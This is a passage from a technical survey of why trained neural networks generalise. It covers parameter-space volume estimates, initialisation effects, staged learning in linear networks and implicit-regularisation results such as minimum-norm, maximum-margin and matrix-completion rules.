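A plain random walk would spend nearly all its time among the most common kinds of network. Here, each visit raises the estimate for the current pair, which makes the walk less likely to return. If one pair contains a thousand times as many networks as another, the walk will visit them equally often only when its estimate for the first is a thousand times larger, so equal tallies indicate that the estimates have the right ratios. The early rounds, with a large f, give rough ratios, and the later ones refine them.

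To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy, with occasional exchanges between them. They considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy inside a window about ten percentage points wide around the peak. Even so, their longest run took 645 hours.

The counts of networks with no training errors at each test accuracy give the result of random sampling, even on tasks where actually guessing networks until one fits would never finish. These counts fall so steeply on either side of the peak that a random network that fits the training data will almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak.

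The base network had one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected ones. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer (76,282 weights), and a wider one had 128 hidden units instead of 64 (151,862 weights). The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images, divided equally among ten classes, from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Pakman and colleagues also trained the same networks by gradient descent, using either the whole training set at each step (full-batch) or small batches (SGD). Each cell below gives the test accuracy in percent for random sampling, full-batch gradient descent and SGD, in that order.

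| Training set | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 images | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 images | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 images | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 images | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
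| Fashion-MNIST, 300 images | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 images | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient training beat random sampling in every case, but its lead generally shrank as the training set grew. For the base network on MNIST, the lead of full-batch gradient descent fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. The peaks in the counts also sharpened with more data, meaning that the networks that fit the training set became more alike in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. On this view, the earlier studies disagreed because some used small training sets and others used large ones.

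This trend is less certain than it sounds. All twelve leads shrank between 30 and 300 images, but SGD's lead grew slightly in three of six cases between 300 and 600. Percentage points can also mislead when both methods are improving. On MNIST, random sampling with the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, so by that measure gradient descent's advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the advantage shrank by both measures.

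These networks are also very different from ordinary ones. Their weights can only be +1 or −1, so they can't change by the small amounts that gradient descent requires. Pakman and colleagues therefore used a training method designed for binary weights, which may not have the same biases as ordinary SGD. And 600 images are only 1% of the standard MNIST training set. With more data, the gap might close or level off well above zero, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

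Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume is a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data as well as on the network and the training set. If the correct labels for new images were different, the same volumes would count against the hypothesis. A preference for simple functions doesn't have this problem, because it is a property of the architecture and the distribution of its parameters. They therefore see the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias when the true function is simple.

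### The volume around trained networks

Researchers can estimate the volume of parameter space around a single trained network, even for a language model, where counting is impossible. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained parameters and move in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by more than a set amount. They repeat this in many directions and combine the distances to estimate the volume.

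With n parameters, the volume depends on the nth power of the distance. For a model with 31 million parameters, increasing the distance by 1% multiplies the volume by about 10^134,000. The few directions with unusually long distances therefore contribute almost all the volume, and random sampling usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling flat directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimiser already collects. Their estimates are still best treated as lower bounds.

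For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that the probability of a random draw from the initialisation distribution landing in this neighbourhood is about 1 in 10^(360,000,000), so guess-and-check would never find it. The volume hypothesis concerns the relative volumes of solutions that fit, so this small number doesn't refute it. The estimate also covers only one neighbourhood, and networks in other regions of parameter space may behave the same way.

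In a more relevant test, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume around it. Its volume had been larger for much of training and fell below the normal network's at about the time their performance on new images clearly diverged. This is what the volume hypothesis predicts. But the poisoned network generalised badly because it was trained to, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary training avoids such solutions because their volumes are small.

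Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences with an identity. Let A and B be two regions of parameter space with low training loss. The odds that training ends in A instead of B satisfy

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [V(A) / V(B)] + log [d(A) / d(B)]

where V is a region's volume under the initial distribution, and d measures how densely training fills that region compared with the initial distribution. If training sampled exactly from the Bayesian posterior, the second term would be zero whenever the two regions had the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. A weaker claim is that the volume term is larger than the density term, so that volume usually decides the outcome.

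One reason for their doubt is that gradient descent with the right kind of noise added would eventually sample the posterior, but for a deep network this would take unrealistically long. The other reason is that gradient descent moves faster in steep directions. Suppose the loss is ten times more steeply curved in one direction than in another, and starting points are equally spread out in both. After one unit of time, gradient descent with very small steps has shrunk the spread by a factor of e in the flatter direction and e^10 in the steeper one, so the spreads differ by a factor of about 8,100. In the posterior, with a uniform prior, they would differ by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Noise of equal strength in every direction would correct this, but the noise in SGD tends to be stronger in steep directions.

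This discrepancy may not matter if all the points in a low-loss region compute nearly the same function. Scherlis and Belrose therefore find it more plausible that training reaches each region with probability proportional to its volume, even if it doesn't sample fairly within the region. Nobody has tested this directly, which would require measuring the set of starting points from which training reaches each region.

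Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to correct the posterior instead of abandoning it. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are easier to reach than others. If the process settles down within a region, their theory gives the probability density of finding the parameters at w as

p(w) ∝ e^(−L(w) / D)

where L is the loss and D measures how freely SGD moves there. The likelihood in Bayes' rule, for m training examples, is proportional to e^(−m L(w)). Raising p(w) to the power mD therefore recovers it. Statisticians call such a change of exponent tempering. The value of D depends on the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity based on how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks, and on how much of that volume SGD can reach.

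Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested their theory on small networks that had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than an approximate Bayesian sampler did. After a tempering correction, the two distributions almost coincided. However, they chose a length scale in the correction by checking how well the predicted distribution matched the observed one, so the agreement is partly a fit. The theory also assumes large batches. It further assumes a steady state that early training doesn't affect, so it can't be used to show that early training has no lasting effect.

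### How long the starting point matters

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested whether the effect of the starting point disappears with training. They multiplied the random initial weights of residual networks by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained ten networks at each scale on CIFAR-10. They call the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales initialisation memory.

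With a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale of initial weights. But test accuracy ranged from about 85% with the smallest initial weights to 59% with the largest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged. With Adam, at the same learning rate, the spread was only 4.3 points. SGD's test accuracy also stopped depending on the initial scale when Das and colleagues combined a higher learning rate with a penalty on large weights. A standard, well-tuned recipe reduced the spread to zero and gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

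A network with two weights shows why the result of training depends on the initial weights. Let the output be abx, so that only the product ab matters. Gradient descent with very small steps changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, by the same factor, so a² − b² keeps its initial value however long training lasts. A penalty on large weights makes a² − b² decay exponentially. The finite steps of SGD also shrink it, but much more slowly.

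Das and colleagues use this to estimate how quickly the initial scale stops mattering. If η is the learning rate, b the batch size and λ the strength of the penalty, the relevant quantities are

- for plain SGD, the sum of η² over all steps, divided by b;
- for SGD with a penalty, λ times the sum of η;
- for Adam and similar methods, the sum of η.

At a low learning rate η² is tiny, which explains why thousands of extra passes had so little effect. The first quantity was only about 0.01 after 5,000 passes. In runs with a penalty, the spread was 17.4 points when the second quantity was about 0.9, and less than 1 point when it was about 4.7. These formulas come from simplified models, and Das and colleagues present them as a guide rather than a theorem about real networks.

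The result is hard to reconcile with a closed-form account whose prior comes from random networks. The networks in this study rescale the signals after each convolutional layer, so multiplying all the initial weights by a constant should hardly change which functions a random network computes. The prior is then nearly the same at every scale, yet slow SGD produced very different test accuracies at different scales. Peleg and Hein found the same thing with LeNets on a smaller task. When training removes the effect of the starting scale, Das and colleagues attribute good generalisation to the pressures that build up during training rather than to the simplicity bias of the initial network.

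A different closed form, with a prior that includes the effects of the optimiser and the penalty, might still work for the well-tuned recipe. The experiments don't rule this out, but they varied only the scale of the initial weights and mainly compared accuracy. Two runs with equal accuracy may have learned different functions, as Mutlu's pairs of digit classifiers did.

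## Linear networks that learn one direction at a time

Das and colleagues used a network with two multiplied weights to explain why the starting scale can have lasting effects. A two-layer linear network can behave like many copies of that small network, one for each pattern in the data. The two-layer network is the clearest case in which we can derive stages of learning from the equations of gradient descent.

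The network computes W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ maps the input x to a layer of hidden units and W₂ maps the hidden units to the outputs. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. But it changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other.

### The growth of one direction

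Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations exactly for special starting weights. They used squared error and inputs whose features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs.

The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into parts, which we can call directions. Each direction links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, with a strength s. In a dataset of living things, a strong direction might link animals to properties such as moving, and a weaker one might link birds to having wings. The rank of the matrix is the number of directions with non-zero strength.

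Suppose the initial weights send each direction through its own part of the hidden layer, so that the directions don't interfere. Each one then behaves like a network with two weights, a into the hidden layer and b out of it. The network's strength in that direction is u = ab, and its error is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ, the inverse of the learning rate, sets the unit of time. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the weights are balanced, meaning that a = b at the start, they stay equal, and a² + b² is just 2u. So

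τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because s − u is small. To solve the equation, look at the ratio of what the network has learned to what remains, u / (s − u). The equation implies that this ratio grows exponentially at the constant rate 2s/τ. Rearranging gives

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

where u₀ is the starting value. This is an S-shaped curve, which reaches half its final height at

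t = (τ / 2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Apart from the logarithm, the time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its strength.

Suppose two directions have strengths 3 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The network has half learned the strong one at τ ln(2999)/6, or about 1.33τ, and the weak one at τ ln(999)/2, or about 3.45τ.

| Time (in units of τ) | Learned strength, s = 3 | Learned strength, s = 1 | Loss |
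|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

At 2τ the network has learned 98% of the strong direction and 5% of the weak one, so its matrix is approximately rank one. The plateau between the two drops in loss is short here, but a smaller u₀ lengthens it. With u₀ at one millionth, the network has learned half of the strong direction at 2.49τ and half of the weak one at 6.91τ. Going from 10% to 90% still takes 0.73τ for the strong direction and 2.2τ for the weak one, so nearly all the extra time comes before each rise.

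### From special starting weights to random ones

The derivation assumes that the weights are balanced and already line up with the directions in the data. Random Gaussian weights don't satisfy the balance condition, as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out, so Saxe and colleagues also ran simulations from small random weights. Their dataset had 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both a linear network and a network with tanh units, though they warned that the tanh result probably depends on the problem.

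Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, explain why the formula can work from a random start. In their set-up W₁ is random and small, and W₂ is zero. As the starting scale ρ shrinks, training separates into two periods. In the first, the weights turn towards the directions in the data, while the learned strengths and the loss hardly move from their initial values. The length of this period doesn't depend on ρ. The strengths grow only later, at times proportional to ln(1/ρ). By the time c × ln(1/ρ), measured in units of τ, the network has learned the directions whose strength is above

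1 / (2c)

provided it has enough hidden units. This agrees with the earlier formula. For strengths of 3 and 1, the network learns the strong direction at c = 1/6 and the weak one at c = 1/2.

A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the weights are not changing. During the first period, the weights turned towards what the network would later learn while the loss stayed flat.

Martin and colleagues also consider very large networks, in which the number of directions grows with the network's size and their strengths cover a continuous range. The plateaus then merge, and the loss falls gradually. The network still learns the strongest directions first, so a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a strict order of learning. Their results assume uncorrelated inputs and cover how the network fits its training data, not how well it generalises.

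### Narrow networks inside wide ones

For most networks, a singular value decomposition cannot separate training into independent parts. Zhang and colleagues instead base their theory on the number of units a network is effectively using.

Besides adding units with zero weights, as described earlier, we can place a narrow network's solution inside a wider network by splitting a unit in two. A unit with input weights u and output weights v adds φ(x; u)v to the layer's output, where φ is the function the unit applies. Once the narrow network's gradients are all zero, we can replace this unit with two units that both have input weights u, and give them output weights γv and (1 − γ)v. Their contributions add up to φ(x; u)v, so the network's function is unchanged. The gradient for each new unit's output weights is the same as in the narrow network, which is zero. The gradients for the input weights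 are the old gradient multiplied by γ and by 1 − γ, so they are also zero. The wider network is therefore at a fixed point, where gradient descent stops.

Splitting works for every kind of unit, but adding zero-weight units works only if a unit with zero input weights outputs zero. ReLU networks also have fixed points where one unit's weights are a multiple of another's, and linear networks have fixed points where a unit can be any mixture of the others. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, training passed near fixed points of these more specialised types, not near the exact splits.

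In a wider linear network, the corresponding fixed point is always a saddle if additional units could reduce the remaining error. The same is true in other architectures under mild conditions. If those conditions don't hold, the point could be a local minimum, where training would get stuck.

Zhang and colleagues next look for invariant manifolds, which are sets of parameter settings that gradient descent never leaves once it is on them. For example, identical units stay identical, and proportional ReLU units stay proportional. A unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero if its output is then zero for every input. In a linear network, a unit whose weights are a fixed weighted sum of other units' weights stays that way. Each relation reduces the effective number of units by one. If every weight of one ReLU unit is twice the corresponding weight of another, the first contributes four times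 as much output as the second, so a single unit with five times the second's output weights could replace both.

The manifolds connect the saddles. At a saddle with one effective unit, a small change that breaks only one of these relations puts the network on a manifold with two effective units. Gradient descent then keeps the network on that manifold as it approaches a fixed point, which may be the next saddle. So a route between saddles exists, but random weights almost never lie exactly on a manifold, and training follows the route only if something brings the weights close to it.

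### Separation between directions and between units

In linear networks, the units' weights come to point almost the same way because some directions are stronger than others. While all the weights are tiny, the output is almost zero, so the error is almost the whole target. During this phase, every unit's weights grow exponentially along each direction, at a rate proportional to that direction's strength. If the weights start at about 0.001 and two directions have strengths 3 and 1, then by the time the strong component has grown a thousandfold, to 1, the weak one has grown only tenfold (the cube root of a thousand), to 0.01. Since all the units are now nearly aligned, the network acts as if it had one unit.

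In general, if the weights start at a small size ε, the component along the second direction has reached about

ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

when the first reaches 1. With strengths of 3 and 2.9, this is about 0.8, so the network learns the two directions practically together.

Attention works differently. An attention head uses query and key weights to decide which parts of the input to combine. In linear self-attention, a simplified version that Zhang and colleagues analysed, these two sets of weights multiply each other. This makes the head's output quadratic in them, and larger heads grow disproportionately fast. The simplest equation of this type is dv/dt = v², with the solution

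v(t) = 1 / (1/v₀ − t)

If two heads start at 0.002 and 0.001, then at t = 499 the first has reached 1 while the second is only about 0.002. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would have reached 0.5 by then. So one head grows large while the others stay close to zero, then a second head grows, and so on.

The stages in the linear case come from the data, and those in the quadratic case from differences between the random initial weights. Zhang and colleagues note that the resulting networks also differ inside. Separation between directions gives low-rank weights, with many units sharing each direction, while separation between units gives sparse weights, with a few active units and the rest near zero. The random seed can therefore determine which attention head the network uses. But swapping all the weights of two heads in a layer doesn't change the function the network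 computes, so runs that use different heads may still behave identically.

What counts as a simple solution also depends on the architecture:

| Architecture | Unit | A simpler solution has | Source of the stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | Hidden neuron | Lower rank | Unequal strengths in the data |
| ReLU, fully connected | Hidden neuron | Fewer kinks | Conjectured to be separation between directions |
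| Convolutional | Kernel | Fewer kernels | Unequal strengths, in the linear version |
| Linear self-attention | Attention head | Fewer heads | Unequal initial weights |

A kink is a place where the slope of the network's output changes abruptly, and a kernel is a small filter that a convolutional network applies across an image. A function that needs only one attention head might need many ReLU neurons, so these measures don't give a single ranking of functions that holds for all networks. A prior based on them would have to change with the architecture, as Teney and colleagues found for the priors of random networks.

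### What removes the stages

Since the stages have different causes, they should respond differently to changes in the network and the data. Zhang and colleagues checked this in simulations with three directions, with strengths in proportion to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Adding neurons to the linear network had little effect on the plateaus. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened them, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. Making all the strengths equal removed every plateau except the initial one from the linear network, but only shortened the attention model's plateaus.

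They also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to distinguish two handwritten digits. The middle plateau was longer for pairs that are harder to tell apart. The strength that governs this plateau in the linear network is 3.90 for 0 and 1, and 1.38 for 3 and 5. The loss dropped as the first and second singular values of the first layer grew, while the third stayed close to zero. Real images can therefore produce the same pattern when the initial weights are small enough.

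Larger initial weights usually make the stages less distinct. In the earlier example, starting both directions at 0.1 moves the half-learned times to 0.56τ and 1.10τ. The weak direction is already 10% learned when training begins, and the two rises overlap. If the initial weights are larger still, or suitably chosen, a network can start closer to a global minimum than to a saddle. Researchers call this "lazy" learning, and the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes its training dynamics as essentially linear.

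Linear networks can also learn in stages when their initial weights are large. Zhang and colleagues started networks with large, low-rank weights plus a small disturbance. The loss fell immediately and then reached a plateau, without a slow start near zero. When the initial rank was exactly what the task required, the loss dropped quickly with no plateau, yet the final weights still had low rank. Whether a plateau appeared depended on whether the network started close to a manifold with too few effective units.

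Tanh networks fail a different condition. A tanh unit is almost linear near zero, so small weights first line up in one direction, as in a linear network. As the weights grow, the units start to squash their inputs and proportional units no longer stay proportional, so nothing keeps the network near a one-unit solution. Zhang and colleagues think such networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general, which supports Saxe and colleagues' warning about their own tanh result.

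### What is proved, and what happens in deeper networks

Zhang and colleagues prove that the embedded fixed points and the invariant manifolds exist in many types of deep network. They also prove the separation between directions, but for a simplified system that describes linear networks only while their weights are small. Their derivation of the separation between units is also limited to small weights. The rest of their account of how training moves between saddles is heuristic.

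Mathematicians have proved the whole sequence for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights and the chains don't cross, in the limit of vanishingly small initial weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the proofs to a broader class of two-layer networks, and to deep diagonal networks whose weights start in generic directions. For fully connected linear networks, there are results for uncorrelated inputs and special starting weights, and Martin and colleagues add one for random starting weights. With correlated inputs, it is still an open problem which saddles a fully connected network visits after the first.

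*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) proves part of one step for nonlinear networks that are homogeneous. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. If such a network starts close enough to a saddle where some hidden neurons have zero weights, it stays nearby for a long time. The small weights remain small but settle into a direction. In experiments, training then moved to another saddle with the same kind of structure, but Kumar and Haupt couldn't prove that it must.

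Kumar and Haupt also turned the pattern into an algorithm that starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights and trains again. This resembles the staged procedure that Hebbar and Hubinger imagined, in which the circuits already present determine what comes next. But Kumar and Haupt propose their algorithm as a way to train networks, not to predict what ordinary training will find.

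Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the next saddle a network reaches depends only on the current one or also on earlier ones. If only the current one matters, a checkpoint taken at a plateau contains everything needed to predict the next stage. Otherwise, two networks at almost the same plateau could learn different things next.

The length of the first plateau is now much better understood. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, consider deep networks with smooth units, one output, and very small initial weights of size ε in the first r layers. The other layers have ordinary weights. A chain with a single weight w in each small layer shows the main idea. The output is proportional to w^r, so the gradient for one small weight is proportional to the product of the other r − 1:

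dw/dt ∝ Γ w^(r−1)

Here Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. If r is 1, w grows at a constant speed and the escape time hardly depends on ε. If r is 2, growth is exponential and the time is proportional to ln(1/ε)/Γ. If r is 3 or more, the time is proportional to 1/(Γε^(r−2)). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore makes the plateau about 1.5 times as long with two small layers, 10 times as long with three, and 100 times as long with four. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same scaling holds for full nonlinear networks. The width and the number of ordinary layers change only the constant factor.

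They tested the formula on handwritten digits and colour photographs. After fitting the constant in one setting, they closely predicted the escape times in others. The predictions also held under SGD.

By the same analysis, networks do not always learn one feature at a time. When the target is a sum of several features and the network has a single output, all the features begin to grow together. Their relative sizes depend on the target and the correlations among the inputs. Features that point in opposing directions can partly cancel, which lowers Γ and lengthens the plateau. Zhang and colleagues note that in a linear network with one output, a single hidden unit can already express any function the network can compute, so there are no intermediate saddles for training to pass through.

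The escape formula covers only the first departure from zero and requires Γ > 0. In a parity problem, no single input correlates with the label, so Γ is zero. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) shows that a network can represent a parity rule on k of D inputs with a number of units proportional to k, however large D is. But to detect the rule from gradients with a fixed amount of noise, the initial network needs an effective width that grows roughly as D^(k−1). More precise gradients reduce the width required. A solution that needs few units may therefore be hard to find, so we can't infer the order of learning from unit counts alone.

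### When the order affects the final solution

If the data determine a single best matrix and the hidden layer is wide enough to express it, the order in which the network learns the directions doesn't affect the final function. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, the network ends up with both directions, whichever it learned first. Every local minimum of a linear network with squared error is also a global minimum, so training can't get permanently stuck in a worse one. A closed-form description of the final function then only requires finding the matrix with the lowest loss.

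When there are r directions to learn but the hidden layer is only wide enough for h of them, each choice of h directions has its own family of fixed points. Saxe and colleagues explain that all of these families are unstable except the one that contains the h strongest directions, so the network ends with the best approximation its rank allows.

An early intervention doesn't change this. Suppose a network with one hidden unit first trains on examples that teach only the direction of strength 1. When training continues on the full data, any small component along the direction of strength 3 initially grows at a rate of (3 − 1)/τ. If it starts at 0.001, it takes roughly 3.5τ to become large, and then it displaces the weaker direction. The head start doesn't last because the weak direction leaves most of the error in place, so the strong one still has a gradient. In the earlier example of rules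 A and B, a head start lasted because either rule could remove all the error.

The order does matter when training stops early. At 2τ the network in the example is almost entirely rank-one, and by 5τ it has both directions. Rawal and DeWeese make the same point about deep networks, which lack whatever hasn't emerged by the end of training. A formula can still predict the result, as the threshold of 1/(2c) does for linear networks, but it has to include the stopping time and the starting scale, which a score based only on the finished solutions leaves out.

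The order can also matter after unlimited training if several solutions have zero loss. For example, if a model outputs β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and its only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, any pair with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits perfectly. Ordinary linear regression, trained by gradient descent from zero, changes β₁ twice as much as β₂ at every step and ends at (0.8, 0.4).

In a two-layer diagonal network, each coefficient is a product of two weights. With balanced weights and very small steps, β₁ and β₂ change at rates proportional to 2β₁ and β₂, each multiplied by the remaining error. The circuits for rules B and A changed in the same way in the earlier example. If both coefficients start at 0.001, training ends with β₁ at about 0.98 and β₂ at about 0.03.

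A closed-form rule also gives the right answer in this case. As the initial weights shrink towards zero, such networks converge to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients). Here that solution is (1, 0). *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* shows that a modified version of this norm gives the final solution for a broader class of networks. So a rule about finished solutions can summarise a process in which one coefficient grows first and blocks another.

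The summary is exact only in the limit as the starting values shrink to zero. If β₁ starts at 0.001 and β₂ at 0.1, training ends at about (0.23, 1.53), far from the smallest-norm solution. If both starting values are a million times smaller, with the same ratio between them, β₂ ends at about 0.003. It is harder to determine whether a similar rule exists for full matrices with missing entries, where training from small weights often favours low rank.

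## Matrix completion and the search for a formula

When a two-layer diagonal network starts from tiny weights, training ends at the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those that fit the training data. Researchers have looked for similar rules for other networks. They want a function R such that whenever gradient descent fits the training data perfectly, it ends at the perfect fit with the lowest R. Such a function would describe the network's inductive bias in closed form.

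### Smallest norm and largest margin

Linear regression has such a function. The model's output is w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The loss is squared error, and all the weights start at zero. The proof takes two steps:

1. The gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the final weights w are a weighted sum of them too.
2. Any other fitting solution equals w + v, where v·x = 0 for every training input x. So v is at right angles to w, and |w + v|² = |w|² + |v|², which is larger than |w|².

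R is therefore the ℓ2 norm |w|, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This is why linear regression ended at (0.8, 0.4) in the earlier example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2. From any other starting point, training ends at the fitting solution nearest to that point. Vardi and Shamir (2020) show in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that the same holds if the output passes through a strictly increasing function such as tanh and training reaches zero loss.

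Classification usually uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is w·x multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some w makes m positive for every example. Doubling that w lowers the loss, so no finite w is best and the weights grow forever. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the direction of w still converges to the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

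The nearest examples determine the direction because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−m). If one example has m = 10 and another has m = 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. This gap widens as the weights grow, until only the nearest examples matter.

The theorem holds for any starting point, if the steps are small enough. But convergence is very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance from the limiting direction falls as 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, as 1/t, so a classifier can keep improving long after its training loss is close to zero.

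The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that this result helps explain generalisation, because standard bounds guarantee low error for classifiers with large margins. But the rule depends on the loss and the optimiser. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that it holds for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of m, but not for losses that fall more slowly. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam has a different bias.

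### A formula that includes the starting scale

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the exact quantity that a diagonal linear network minimises at every starting scale. In their model, each coefficient is a difference of squares, β_i = u_i² − v_i², and every u_i and v_i starts at α. If gradient descent with very small steps fits the data, it ends at the fitting solution with the lowest value of

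Q(β) = α² × the sum over i of q(β_i / α²)

where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

When z is small, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α gives the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. When z is large, q(z) grows like |z| log |z|. The logarithm changes so slowly that it is almost constant, so a tiny α gives the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. In the example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, the formula gives (0.80, 0.39) at α = 1, (0.95, 0.10) at α = 0.1 and (0.995, 0.01) at α = 0.01.

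This choice can determine whether the network generalises. Suppose only r of the d true coefficients are non-zero. The ℓ1 solution then needs on the order of r log d examples to predict well, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. With fewer examples than the ℓ2 solution needs, a network that starts from large weights fits the training data but predicts new data badly.

The ℓ1 rule can require extremely small starting weights. *Compressive Sensing*, a survey from 2026, bounds how far the final ℓ1 norm exceeds the minimum. With two layers, squaring a small α, the scale of the starting weights, only about halves the bound. With L > 2 layers, the bound shrinks as α^(L−2), so deeper networks approach the ℓ1 solution at more practical starting scales.

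*Compressive Sensing* also describes these results more generally. Among the solutions that fit the data, training ends at the one closest to the starting point, according to a measure of distance that depends on the network. We know the measure for diagonal networks, but according to the survey, it may be hard to tell whether one exists for other networks.

### Two rules for filling in a matrix

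In matrix completion, we know some entries of a matrix and want to predict the rest. The rows might be people, the columns films and the entries ratings. A two-layer linear network can do this by learning a product W₂W₁ that matches the known entries. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the product can be any matrix, so the architecture doesn't determine the missing entries. Yet networks trained from small initial weights often recover the whole matrix when it has low rank.

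In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training from vanishingly small weights minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. They proved this in a special case. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, proposed instead that training follows a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start with the zero matrix.
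2. Add a small rank-one matrix in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
3. Train at this rank until the gradient is zero.
4. If the loss is still not at its minimum, return to step 2 and allow one more rank.

Li and colleagues extend the staged growth of linear networks to matrices with missing entries. They prove that training matches the first stage if one direction is strictly better than the others at the start. For later stages, they need further assumptions, including one about how training approaches each saddle point.

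The two rules often agree, but Li and colleagues constructed a case where they don't. Six entries of a symmetric 4 by 4 matrix are known, each either 1 or 100. One completion has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400, the smallest possible. Another has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Training from vanishingly small weights converges to the rank-one completion, so the conjecture is false in general.

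### A norm that grows without limit

The nuclear norm might simply have been the wrong norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give an example that rules out every norm at once. Their matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is unknown. Its two singular values always multiply to 1, so as one grows the other shrinks:

| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
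|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

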